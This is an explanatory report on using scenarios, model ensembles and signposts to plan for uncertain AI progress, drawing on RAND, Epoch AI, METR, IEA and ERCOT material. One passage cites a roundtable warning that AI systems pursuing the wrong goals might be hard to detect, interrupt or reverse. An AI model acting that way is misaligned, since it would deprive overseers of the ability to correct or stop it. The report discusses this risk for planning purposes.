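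Some AI forecasting models are already close to exploratory modelling. Tom Davidson's 2023 model simulates what happens once AI begins to speed up AI research. According to Sarma and colleagues, its main contribution is to make the necessary assumptions explicit. It shows that whether people expect a gradual or sudden transition depends largely on how fast they think AI can take over researchers' work. Analysts also use scenario discovery to find the few assumptions that matter most, but they look for those that make a plan fail, and Davidson's model has no plan to test.

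### Proposals for exploratory modelling

Several people have proposed including plans in the analysis of AI futures. One proposal, made a few years ago, would simulate governments, AI companies and users as separate actors, each following its own rules. Each candidate policy would combine measures such as transparency rules and funding for safety research. A search program would look for combinations that can't do better on one goal without doing worse on another, and analysts would then test these in tens of thousands of futures. The proposal doesn't include a working model, and its author called the examples rough and preliminary.

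A 2026 proposal suggests building one open-source model for AI policy organisations, or a consultancy to adapt such a model to each of them. Its main example is a Chinese move against Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. The example has three kinds of attack (two kinds of blockade or an invasion) and four outcomes for the factories (production continues, or stops for one of several reasons). The United States may or may not have stockpiled chips, and the Netherlands may or may not restrict exports of chip-making machines. That already makes 48 combinations, which the author thinks is too many for traditional scenario planning, but the author says that someone should test this assumption.

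The same author lists several obstacles. Policy organisations may not have time to use such a model. Companies and governments may keep developments secret until it is too late to react, which would make signposts much less useful. And if many organisations used the same model, they might all fail in the same way, as British energy modellers may have done in the 2000s.

The author had not seen any computational exploratory modelling in AI governance. Companies and governments may have done some since, as they don't have to publish such work. Sarma and colleagues reviewed surveys, prediction markets, computing-based models and extrapolated trends, and mentioned exploratory scenario modelling only as a possible supplement to current methods. RAND, which developed robust decision making, has apparently not yet published a full application of it to AGI.

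### RAND's advice on forecasts and triggers

Sarma and colleagues want planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to pick a date and plan for it. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for early AGI the same way. They also want more conditional forecasts. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help to an official deciding what to do, unless the forecast also shows how a decision would change that chance.

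The advice is also to tie changes of plan to observable triggers, such as AI systems that can complete several-week software projects on their own, and AI doing more than half of AI research. At that point, planners who had assumed that AGI was far off should reconsider.

Different policies need different triggers. Security measures should take effect when a dangerous ability first appears, even if nobody is selling it, because a model that can help design a pathogen is already a risk. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses start to appear in the labour market, but governments must set up the programmes years earlier. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

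A later chapter warns against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. The report concludes that indicators are useful for structuring regular assessments, but that planners should not commit to specific responses in advance. This approach is less binding than the power company's adaptive plan, which sets the response beforehand. Officials can use their judgement, but they can also do nothing, as most of Shell's managers did at first.

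Triggers also have to be measurable. METR, which produces the best-known time-horizon figures, said in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A software project of several weeks is far beyond that, so AI systems might pass the first of RAND's triggers before anyone could confirm it. The second trigger depends largely on information inside AI companies. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to start recording this information in a standard form.

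The report also considers whether governments should simply prepare for early AGI because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues prefer measures that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. They point out that hasty rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and that this harm is hard to see because nobody can count the inventions that were never made. Taken to extremes, the argument for preparing early could also justify almost any precaution.

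These plans are robust in the sense used by Lempert and colleagues, but Sarma and colleagues chose them by argument, without running them through a model. They concede that many of the preparations might not be ready in time if AGI arrives within a few years. A model could at least show how early AGI would have to arrive for each measure to be too late.

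## What would a large ensemble for AI planning look like?

Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place before AI systems gain a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a long cyberattack without human help. The safeguard, which could be a testing laboratory or better-protected computer networks, will take years to build. To test this plan against thousands of futures, analysts would need the same four ingredients as the power company.

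| Ingredient | For this plan |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties | How fast AI improves, what limits computing power, how quickly people adopt AI, how other governments respond |
| Actions | Start the safeguard now or later, pay to finish it sooner, cap the largest training runs, tax or subsidise AI hardware |
| Model | Equations that link computing power to ability, ability to use, and use to benefits and harm |
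| Measures of success | Whether the safeguard is ready in time, its cost, economic output, jobs, harm from misuse |

The first two rows depend on who is planning. A cap on training runs is an action for the American government, but an uncertainty for an AI company or a small country. People will also disagree about the measures, because a cap that delays a dangerous ability by a year might also delay a useful medicine by a year.

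The model is probably the hardest part to supply. Companies decide how much to spend on computing power based on what they expect to earn. Their earnings depend on how many people use AI, which depends on how good it is, and that depends on the spending. If analysts sampled all these quantities separately, many of the futures they generated would make no sense.

### What Epoch AI's model can test

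The closest existing candidate may be *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It has three parts that form a loop. Investment buys *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Effective compute lets AI take over more work tasks from people. This automation raises economic output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

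The second step uses a simple rule. AI starts with a small share s of tasks, and the share begins to rise once effective compute passes a certain point. From there it rises by the same amount each time effective compute grows tenfold:

share of tasks automated = s + (1 − s) × (tenfold increases since the starting point ÷ G)

G is the number of tenfold increases between the starting point and full automation. Suppose the starting share s is 10% and full automation takes 10³⁶ operations (both figures are invented). If G is 6, the automated share begins to rise at 10³⁰ operations and reaches 55% at 10³³. If G is 2, the share is still 10% at 10³³ and rises to 100% between 10³⁴ and 10³⁶. A government that used automation as a signpost would get much less warning if G were 2.

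Users can change G, the returns to research, the cost of expanding computing power quickly, and the physical limits on chips and software. The model runs in a web browser and shows results in real time, so thousands of runs should be practical. Epoch AI encourages researchers to vary the inputs systematically.

Users can also test some policies by capping the largest training run, taxing hardware, or raising or lowering the returns to AI research to imitate a subsidy or a tax. In the equations, a system can partly make up for a smaller training run by using more computing power each time it works on a task, which offers one way around a cap. In Epoch AI's example, using 100 times more computing power per task has the same effect as a training run ten times larger, so a cap of 10³⁰ operations might allow abilities that would otherwise need 10³¹.

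But *GATE* is poorly suited to judging whether a cap is a good idea. In the model, a single benevolent planner makes all the investments to give people as much consumption as possible over time. A cap takes away some of the planner's options, and the model has no accidents or attacks for it to prevent. In the basic version, a cap can therefore never improve the result, however many futures analysts test.

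They could partly fix this by adding their own measure. The model outputs the size of the largest training run over time, so they could choose a dangerous size and check whether the safeguard is ready before a run reaches it. They would still miss much of what companies and governments do. The model has a single planner, so companies don't race each other, hold back systems, or release them early to beat a rival. It also leaves out wages, prices and shortages of training data, and workers who lose their tasks either move smoothly to other work or leave the labour force for good. Epoch AI lists all of these as limitations.

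The range of futures also has no real counterpart to the OECD's scenario in which AI progress stalls. An optional feature makes the planner unsure whether automation will stop short of 100%, which can reduce investment, but the true path always reaches full automation eventually. A user could imitate a stall by making full automation unreachable.

### Models of takeoff and timelines

Two other candidates describe AI research in more detail than they do the wider economy. Davidson's model covers the *takeoff*, in which AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project's timelines model uses the trend in time horizons to estimate when AI could take over the programming in AI research, and how much that would speed up the research.

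| Model | What it represents | Main omissions | Can it test a policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Investment, automation and economic growth | Harm, competition, how governments react | Yes, for caps, taxes and subsidies, but only their economic effects |
| Davidson | How AI speeds up AI research | Harm, how governments react | Indirectly |
| AI Futures Project | When AI can automate AI research, and what follows | Use of AI in the wider economy, how governments react | Indirectly |

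"Indirectly" means that analysts would enter the policy as a change to an input, such as slower growth in computing power. They would have to decide beforehand how much the policy slows that growth, which is often what people disagree about.

It is also unclear how far to trust these models. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to examine influential AI forecasting models as critically as others examine climate and economic models. This would include challenging the core assumptions, publishing sensitivity tests, and comparing predictions with events as they happen. They also say forecasting organisations should be independent of the companies whose futures they predict.

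### A safeguard that may arrive too late

A much smaller model is enough to show what the government could learn from an ensemble. The example is illustrative, but its starting point and range of paces are based on published measurements. In March 2026 METR evaluated a system with a time horizon of at least 16 hours for software tasks, at a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The slowest pace in the example is 207 days per doubling, close to the longer-term trend of seven months.

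As in the example of the 24-month testing laboratory, the dangerous ability appears once the horizon reaches a certain length:

days until the danger = doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ 16)

The government expects to finish its safeguard in December 2028, about 990 days after the start. The table tries three danger levels.

| Danger level | Doublings needed | Days at the fastest pace | Days at the slowest pace | Safeguard is late if a doubling takes less than |
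|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 301 | 700 | 293 days |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 620 | 1,442 | 142 days |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 761 | 1,770 | 116 days |

The safeguard is late at every pace in the range at the first level, but whether it is late at the other two depends on the pace. If officials think a work-year is the right level, they only have to judge whether the horizon will double faster than once every 142 days.

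They can also test paying to finish the safeguard a year earlier. It is then never late at the third level, and at the second it is late only if a doubling takes less than about 90 days. At the first level, it is still late if a doubling takes less than 185 days. An official who fears work-month systems should therefore look for a quicker safeguard or a way to slow AI down.

The share of futures in which the original plan would be late depends on how analysts sample them, so it isn't the probability that the plan will be late. The share would be 45% at the second level and 23% at the third if they sampled the doubling time evenly, but 66% and 41% if they evenly sampled the number of doublings per year.

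The model is one line of arithmetic, so none of this needed a computer. An ensemble becomes useful when the doubling time depends on chips, spending and government action, and the cutoffs are no longer easy to calculate.

### What the example hides

The starting point is uncertain, because METR can't yet reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 32 hours, the safeguard would be late at the second level whenever the horizon doubled in less than 166 days, instead of 142.

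This also causes problems for signposts. Suppose the government could rush out a simpler safeguard in 300 days. If it started when the horizon reached one work-month, it would have 319 days before the horizon reached one work-year, even at the fastest pace. That would be enough time, but a horizon of one work-month, like RAND's trigger of several-week projects, is far beyond what METR can now measure. Longer tests would help, but they would require timing skilled people on tasks that take about a month. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI tests often stop being useful within two years of release, because systems get nearly everything right.

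The growth may not be exponential either. If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling could take less time than the last. If chips or data run short, each could take more. A change of 10% per doubling is enough to move the second-level result a long way:

| Each doubling takes | Safeguard is late if the first doubling takes less than | Share of evenly sampled futures in which it is late |
|---|---|---|
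| 10% less time than the last | 190 days | 86% |
| The same time | 142 days | 45% |
| 10% more time than the last | 105 days | 14% |

Analysts should therefore sample the shape of the growth as well as its pace.

The danger level is a judgement, and more runs won't improve it. Raising it from one work-month to three work-years multiplies the time until the danger arrives by 2.5, which is slightly more than the difference between the fastest and slowest pace. METR's figures also come mainly from software tasks, so they may be somewhat informative about cyberattacks but much less so about designing a virus. The figures are for tasks that a system completes half the time, but an attacker might be satisfied with one success in ten. Experts on the particular danger would have to set the level, and they may disagree.

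### Can AI make scenarios cheaper?

Building the model takes experts' time, and some researchers have tried to replace the experts with AI. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one language model play all five experts on a panel planning Germany's energy transition. The experts came from fields such as policy, technology and public opinion, and the instructions were for them to argue and not agree too quickly.

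The panel chose 15 factors, such as the strictness of climate policy, and gave each three possible states. It then scored the effect of each state on every state of the other factors, from −3 to +3, for a cross-impact analysis like the one researchers used to check the IPCC's storylines. This requires 15 × 14 × 3 × 3 = 1,890 scores, which would take a human panel more than 31 hours at one minute each. A combination of states is consistent if every factor is in the state that gets the highest total score from the others.

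A program then varied the scores, making larger changes where the simulated panel had been less confident, and produced 10,000 pathways from 2025 to 2050. A second simulated panel, with ten stakeholders such as unions and investors, picked one pathway, and a third turned it into numbers for energy models.

Ross and Ross say the method can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, at almost no extra cost. That is plausible, but they did not report a measured comparison of time or cost, and did not compare the simulated experts with real ones. The study has not been peer reviewed, and one of its two authors works at Google, which makes the language model they used. Still, they kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, a record few human workshops leave, so critics can check how the panel reached each score.

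The 10,000 pathways are also less varied than they sound. They all start from the opinions of one language model, so if it misjudges hydrogen, most of them will probably inherit the mistake. The instructions also told the stakeholder panel to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050 and to screen out those with backsliding or sudden jumps that lacked a credible story. A planner who wanted to find out where a plan fails would want to keep those. (For AI planning there would also be an awkward conflict of interest, since the simulated experts would come from a company whose products are under discussion.)

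*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a planning program that generates stories without a language model. Analysts write rules that list who can act, what each action requires and what it changes. The program looks for every outcome that a limited number of events can reach and returns one story for each. The researchers argue that stories written by language models read smoothly but often contradict themselves.

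A test of the program covered six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021, with 65 types of action and at most five events per story. The program found eight outcomes in about eight seconds on a laptop, and these included wars between five of the 15 pairs of countries. Three of those five pairs had fought by the start of 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and no other pair had. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three about 2% of the time.

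This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers wrote the rules after these wars had begun. They present the comparison as an illustration rather than an independent test. Many people in 2021 would also have named some of the same pairs without a computer.

The program did worse on shipping. For the Suez Canal, it found the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but it missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. Abdelwahed and colleagues explain that a stoppage needs more events than the limit of five allowed, though raising the limit to seven added no new outcomes. For the Panama Canal, the program found a diversion but attributed it to a blockage instead of a drought. The shipping company Maersk also moved some cargo across Panama by rail, which the program could not have found because its rules did not include a railway.

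So the stories are becoming easy to produce, but someone still has to decide what can happen in them. British energy planners got this wrong when they left out privatisation. A language model might help by suggesting missing actions for people to check, though neither study tested this.

### When everyone uses the same model

A good model of AI and its effects would be expensive, so governments and research groups might reasonably share one. They would split the cost, and more people would look for mistakes, but any mistake they missed would affect everyone's plans.

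Suppose ten organisations plan for AI, and any one model has a 20% chance of leaving out an important danger. On average, two organisations will miss the danger whether they share a model or not. The difference is in how the misses fall:

| | Chance that at least one organisation misses the danger | Chance that all ten miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 89% | 1 in 10 million |
| One shared model | 20% | 20% |

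Whether organisations should share one model or use separate ones depends on the danger. If every organisation has to be ready, as when each must protect its own network, a shared model is better. If a warning from one organisation is enough to alert the others, separate models are much safer. This is probably true of many dangers in AI planning, provided that the other organisations listen.

Real models would fall somewhere between these rows, because they share some assumptions. Both *GATE* and Davidson's model link AI's abilities to effective compute. If a new kind of algorithm gave AI abilities that this measure doesn't capture, both could be wrong about the timing in the same way. Similarly, the AI Futures Project's model, the OECD's extrapolation and the example above are all based on METR's time horizons.

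Organisations could share the software and still keep their own ranges, danger levels and measures of success. That protects them against a bad range, but they would all still share any error in the equations, so at least some of them should build a model with a different structure. Simulated experts can share errors too. Ross and Ross mention that different AI models could play the different experts. This would be better than having one model play them all, but language models are trained on much of the same text and may still make the same mistakes.

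## Does the evidence from energy planning transfer to AI?

The evidence on scenarios and ensembles comes mostly from planning power systems, water supplies and freight routes. A government that relies on it for AI assumes that its own problem is similar enough. Some findings depend only on arithmetic or on how people choose scenarios, but others depend on a working model of the system, which energy planners have and AI planners mostly don't.

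### The case for transfer

AI planners disagree about the model, the probabilities and the values, the three things that make uncertainty deep. Sarma and colleagues describe a dispute over what happens once AI matches people at the main kinds of mental work. Some researchers expect further progress to take years and to be visible from outside. Others expect AI to speed up its own development so much that years of progress take months or weeks, perhaps inside one company. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or new ideas to slow progress for a decade or more, though their critics reply that very capable AI would find ways around the shortages. The economists who criticised World3 made a similar point about scarce fuels, and nobody could settle either dispute by experiment.

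The causes also interact. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) applies Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems because nobody can foresee how failures will combine. Companies are now adding AI agents to systems that were already complex, so Jackson expects such accidents to become normal. If this is right, a planner who tests a plan against one danger at a time will miss the combinations that ensembles are good at finding.

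Lempert (2025) makes the broadest argument in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*. He argues that after 75 years of unprecedented growth in human activity, some transformation of society is inevitable, and experts and decision makers are sure to be surprised. Advice based on predictions can then undermine trust and lead to poor decisions. He recommends using several models, learning as events unfold, and working out robust plans with decision makers and the public.

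He makes this case for societies in transition generally, so applying it to AI is an inference. It is also easier to show that predictions fail in times of rapid change than to show that robust planning succeeds in them. RAND lists water resources, energy and coastal resilience as areas where it uses RDM. Rivers, grids and coasts follow physical laws that engineers know well, even when the people who depend on them are unpredictable.

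### Six points of comparison

The answers in this table are inferences from the evidence on each field.

| Question | Energy planning | AI planning |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a tested causal model? | Yes for the grid, no for politics and long-term demand | Not yet |
| Is there a record of past outcomes? | Yes, several decades | Only for short-term questions |
| Can planners bound the ranges? | Often, though they have set them too narrow | For some inputs, and only for a few years |
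| Is there time to analyse before acting? | Usually | Perhaps not |
| Do published scenarios change behaviour? | Somewhat | Probably more |
| Can planners undo mistakes? | Mostly, at a cost | Perhaps not the worst ones |

Engineers can check a model of power flows against what the grid does every day. AI also has a few regularities, such as the scaling laws that link computing power and data to performance. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, scaling laws as medium, and specific dates and economic forecasts as low. Models used to plan for AI are therefore more reliable about what goes into AI than about its effects, which decide whether most plans succeed. Energy models have a milder form of the same weakness. The British scenarios mostly went wrong about politics, industry and the pace of change rather than about how a power station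 works.

Energy planning and AI differ more clearly in their records of past outcomes. No forecast of AGI has come due, and Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI that found experts' predictions indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed ones. Sarma and colleagues compare the field to the early days of climate projection and to pandemic planning, where the relevant events are too rare for forecasters to learn how far off they usually are. This is one of the few comparisons between fields that come directly from a source. AI planners have no equivalent of the British misses, which an energy planner can learn from when deciding to widen the range for demand.

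Some ranges are also extremely wide. Estimates of the human brain's computing power, which several AGI forecasts use, differ by orders of magnitude. This uncertainty matters less when forecasting a date than it would when forecasting a cost. Suppose the computing power needed for AGI is uncertain by a factor of a million. If the computing power available to AI developers grows tenfold every year, the date is uncertain by six years. If it grows threefold, the uncertainty is almost thirteen years. A planner can test a plan against either range, but couldn't use a budget that might be wrong by a factor of a million.

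Published forecasts probably change behaviour more in AI than in energy, since a forecast of early AGI can attract money and staff. Sarma and colleagues add that AI companies and forecasters share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same errors. Analysts could include the reaction to forecasts in an ensemble as another uncertain quantity, running each future with no reaction, a weak one and a strong one to see whether a plan still works.

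Whether planners can undo their mistakes depends on the danger. A power company that builds an unnecessary plant loses money but can usually carry on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable at which participants warned that AI systems pursuing the wrong goals might be difficult to detect, interrupt or reverse. Jackson describes a less extreme future, in which AI accidents cost anywhere from millions to billions of dollars and companies learn from them. An adaptive plan suits such accidents because there is time to change course after the first few. It helps little against an irreversible failure unless the signpost appears well before the failure.

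### Which findings carry over?

There is no single answer for all the findings from energy and related fields, because they depend on different things. The first verdict below follows from arithmetic, and the others are inferences.

| Finding | What it depends on | Does it transfer to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The share of runs in which a plan fails is not a probability | How analysts sample | Yes |
| Small sets leave out things that later happen | How people choose scenarios | Plausibly |
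| Teams with shared assumptions make the same mistakes | How modellers work | Plausibly |
| Scenarios lead people to choose more flexible plans | How people react to what they read | Plausibly, but with a risk of overconfidence |
| Ensembles reveal thresholds where the best plan changes | A model that contains the threshold | Only with such a model |
| About 100 runs are enough for most averages | One model of the German power system | No |
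| Preparing for an LNG terminal without building it is robust | Gas supplies and prices in Israel | No |

Small sets of AI scenarios already have gaps like those in the British ones. Jackson's paper, which RAND published, uses four named scenarios. All four assume that advanced AI brings large benefits, and they differ only in the type and scale of the harm. Jackson chose them to show that countries which cope well with AI accidents may overtake those that develop AI first. But a planner who used his scenarios would never test a plan against a future in which AI disappoints, which could be the most important future for a power company building plants to supply data centres.

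The finding that scenarios make people more flexible has some support outside energy, since the experiments and workshops were about fisheries and freight. But many officials may have thought as little about AI as the undergraduates in the overconfidence experiment had about their questions, so a vivid story about an AI takeover or an economic boom might make them too confident that it will happen.

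Thresholds are the hardest finding to transfer. In the Israeli study, the price ratio at which the cheapest plan changed resulted from combining costs and demands that the analysts could estimate separately. In Epoch AI's *GATE* model, by contrast, the user chooses the point at which automation begins to spread, so this threshold would appear in every run of an ensemble. The ensemble could still show something new about how the threshold combines with investment and growth, but it could not show whether the threshold exists.

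### Planning electricity for AI data centres

Energy planning and AI planning overlap when a power company has to decide how much capacity to build for data centres. Engineers understand the grid well, but demand for power from data centres depends on what happens to AI.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, uses four named scenarios for this demand and calls them cases. It introduced them in 2025 and updated them in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026).

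| Case | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Base | AI grows quickly, but money, chips and power supply limit the pace |
| Lift-Off | People adopt AI faster, and industry gradually clears the bottlenecks |
| Headwinds | People adopt AI more slowly, and weak profits and local constraints delay construction |
| High Efficiency | Demand for AI grows as in the Base Case, but each task needs less energy |

In the 2025 edition, the IEA projected that data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030 in the Base Case, and between 700 and 1,700 TWh in 2035 across all four cases, according to the article *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*. A year later, the Base Case projection for 2030 had barely changed, at about 950 TWh, although the largest technology companies were planning to raise their investment by 75% in 2026. The IEA expected shortages of chips,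 equipment and grid connections to offset much of the boom. It moved the Lift-Off case closer to the Base Case for the next few years, and thought demand could be even higher after 2030.

This small set has a gap too. High Efficiency uses the same demand for AI as the Base Case, so no case combines efficient AI with slow adoption. A company worried about building too much would want to test that combination, because it would presumably use less electricity than any of the four. Cheaper AI might lead people to use more of it, though, which would offset some of the saving. The IEA also calls the Base Case its central projection, so readers will probably treat it as a forecast.

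AI's electricity use is very sensitive to small changes in the amount of work done. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If the tenfold fall applied to all their work, they did about 15 times as much of it as the year before. If they had done only 10 times as much, their electricity use would not have grown.

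Physical limits narrow the range for a few years, because companies can't install more servers than manufacturers produce, however strong demand is. The IEA's model starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, and analysts estimate that current production of memory chips can support at most about 25 gigawatts (GW) of AI-ready servers a year through 2027.

ERCOT (2026), which runs most of the Texas grid, reported that large users had asked for more than 438 GW of connections by mid-2026, up from about 63 GW at the end of 2024. Nearly 90% of the requests came from data centres. The highest demand the grid has served is 85.5 GW. Filling the data-centre requests alone would take the world's entire output of AI servers, at 25 GW a year, for about 16 years. The true figure is lower, because cooling and ordinary servers also use some of the power, but most of these data centres clearly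 can't open soon.

Until recently, a company could join the queue just by filling out an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. The IEA warns that project pipelines alone are not a reliable guide to future demand. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* explains that data-centre firms also often ask for a larger connection than they need at first and fill the building with servers gradually.

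The power company can put both uncertainties into a small ensemble. Suppose data-centre firms have asked it for 20 units. It doesn't know what share of this they will build, s, or what share of the connection the finished data centres will use, u:

new demand = 20 × s × u

If s is between 10% and 50% and u is between 50% and 100%, demand is between 1 and 10 units. At today's equipment prices, the large plant is cheaper than the modules when demand is above about 6.7 units, so the company should build the large plant if s × u is more than one-third. This cut-off comes from the company's cost formulas, which its engineers can check, and doesn't depend on beliefs about AI.

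The ensemble is much less useful for predicting which side of the cut-off the company will be on. If the analysts sample both shares evenly, demand is high enough for the large plant in about 16% of futures. If the requests double to 40 units and the analysts keep the same ranges, the large plant becomes the better choice in about 67% of futures. But if the new requests are duplicates from firms that have applied in several regions and will build in only one, real demand has not changed and the analysts should have halved s.

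The method holds for the grid side of the problem but is weak on the AI side. The chip limit helps less than it seems to, because it mostly lets planners bound demand that a new plant would arrive too late to serve. A gas turbine may take around five years to arrive, so a company that ordered one in 2026 might start using it in about 2031, just after the period in which the IEA considers its cases a sound guide.

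ERCOT's response to the surge in connection requests relies less on forecasting AI. It used to study requests one at a time, but each new project could invalidate the studies for those ahead of it. Under rules the state regulator approved in June 2026, ERCOT studies eligible projects together and works out how much power the grid can reliably deliver to each. Its timetable gave developers in the first group until about mid-2027 to put up financial security and prove they control a site. A developer can also connect before all the new lines are ready if it lets ERCOT cut its power when the local grid is under strain.

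These rules resemble an adaptive plan, although that comparison is an inference. The financial security is a signpost, because firms with imaginary projects are unlikely to pay it, and the right to cut a customer's power is a hedge against building too few lines. But a batch study tests one group of projects, not thousands of possible groups. If half the developers drop out at the deadline, ERCOT will have to work out which lines are still worth building. An ensemble could show in advance which lines would be useful no matter which developers stay.

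### Stories, ensembles or signposts when conditions change quickly

By ERCOT's count, the requests in Texas grew from about 230 GW in January 2026 to about 410 GW in late March. If conditions can change this much in a few months, planners may not have time for a year-long study.

Stories that can be written quickly have the advantage when something happens that no model includes. Before the Middle East conflict of 2026, Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling and can't replace. The conflict damaged production there and disrupted shipping. A planning team could write a scenario called "No Helium" in an afternoon and ask what it would mean for data centres. A modeller would first have to add helium to the equations and estimate how long the factories' stocks would last. But the British scenario teams mostly wrote about what had worried people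 in the previous few years, and a team that rewrites its stories every few months might follow the news even more closely.

The argument for automated ensembles is that their most useful results can remain useful when the input numbers change. In the example of the late safeguard, the government's plan failed if the time horizon of AI systems doubled in less than 142 days. A new measurement of the doubling time may change whether the government expects the plan to fail, but it doesn't change the cut-off. If the starting point or the danger level changes, a computer can recalculate the cut-off overnight. This works only while the model's equations remain roughly right. A new kind of algorithm could make the model out of date, and analysts might not notice until the results had misled someone.

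Large studies also need a fixed starting point. ERCOT set a July 2026 deadline for joining the first batch and planned to tell developers in spring 2027 how much power they could have. It could tell later applicants to wait for the next batch, but a government studying AI can't ask AI developers to stop while it finishes the study.

Signposts need the least analysis once planners have chosen them. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They want analysts to follow many indicators in real time, more as they do in quantitative finance. METR estimates that the time horizon has recently doubled every 89 days. At that pace, it would grow about 17-fold between annual reviews but only about twofold between quarterly ones. A government that checks every quarter can therefore set its signpost much closer to the dangerous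 level and still get a warning in time.

But the signpost has to remain informative as models improve. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. The best-known models scored about 43% in 2020 and 86% in 2023, and later ones clustered in the high 80s, so their scores barely distinguished them. Sarma and colleagues also concede that if AGI arrives in the next few years, governments may have to make the most important decisions before the evidence is available.

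For irreversible dangers, speed is mainly a reason to act before any signpost appears. Like Sarma and colleagues, participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable favoured measures that would be useful whenever advanced AI arrives, which they called "no-regrets" actions. The federation's list of options also includes trusted ways for developers to share information about incidents. These measures can be justified without an ensemble, but they may not be enough. People would regret stronger measures, such as limits on training, if the danger were far off.

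For most other decisions, signposts seem the best way to cope with fast change, provided planners choose them in advance. An ensemble is good for choosing them, so speed is a reason to build the model early. The power company can start now because it already has its cost formulas. A ministry worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks has no comparable model, and will probably have to choose its first signposts using a few stories and expert judgement.
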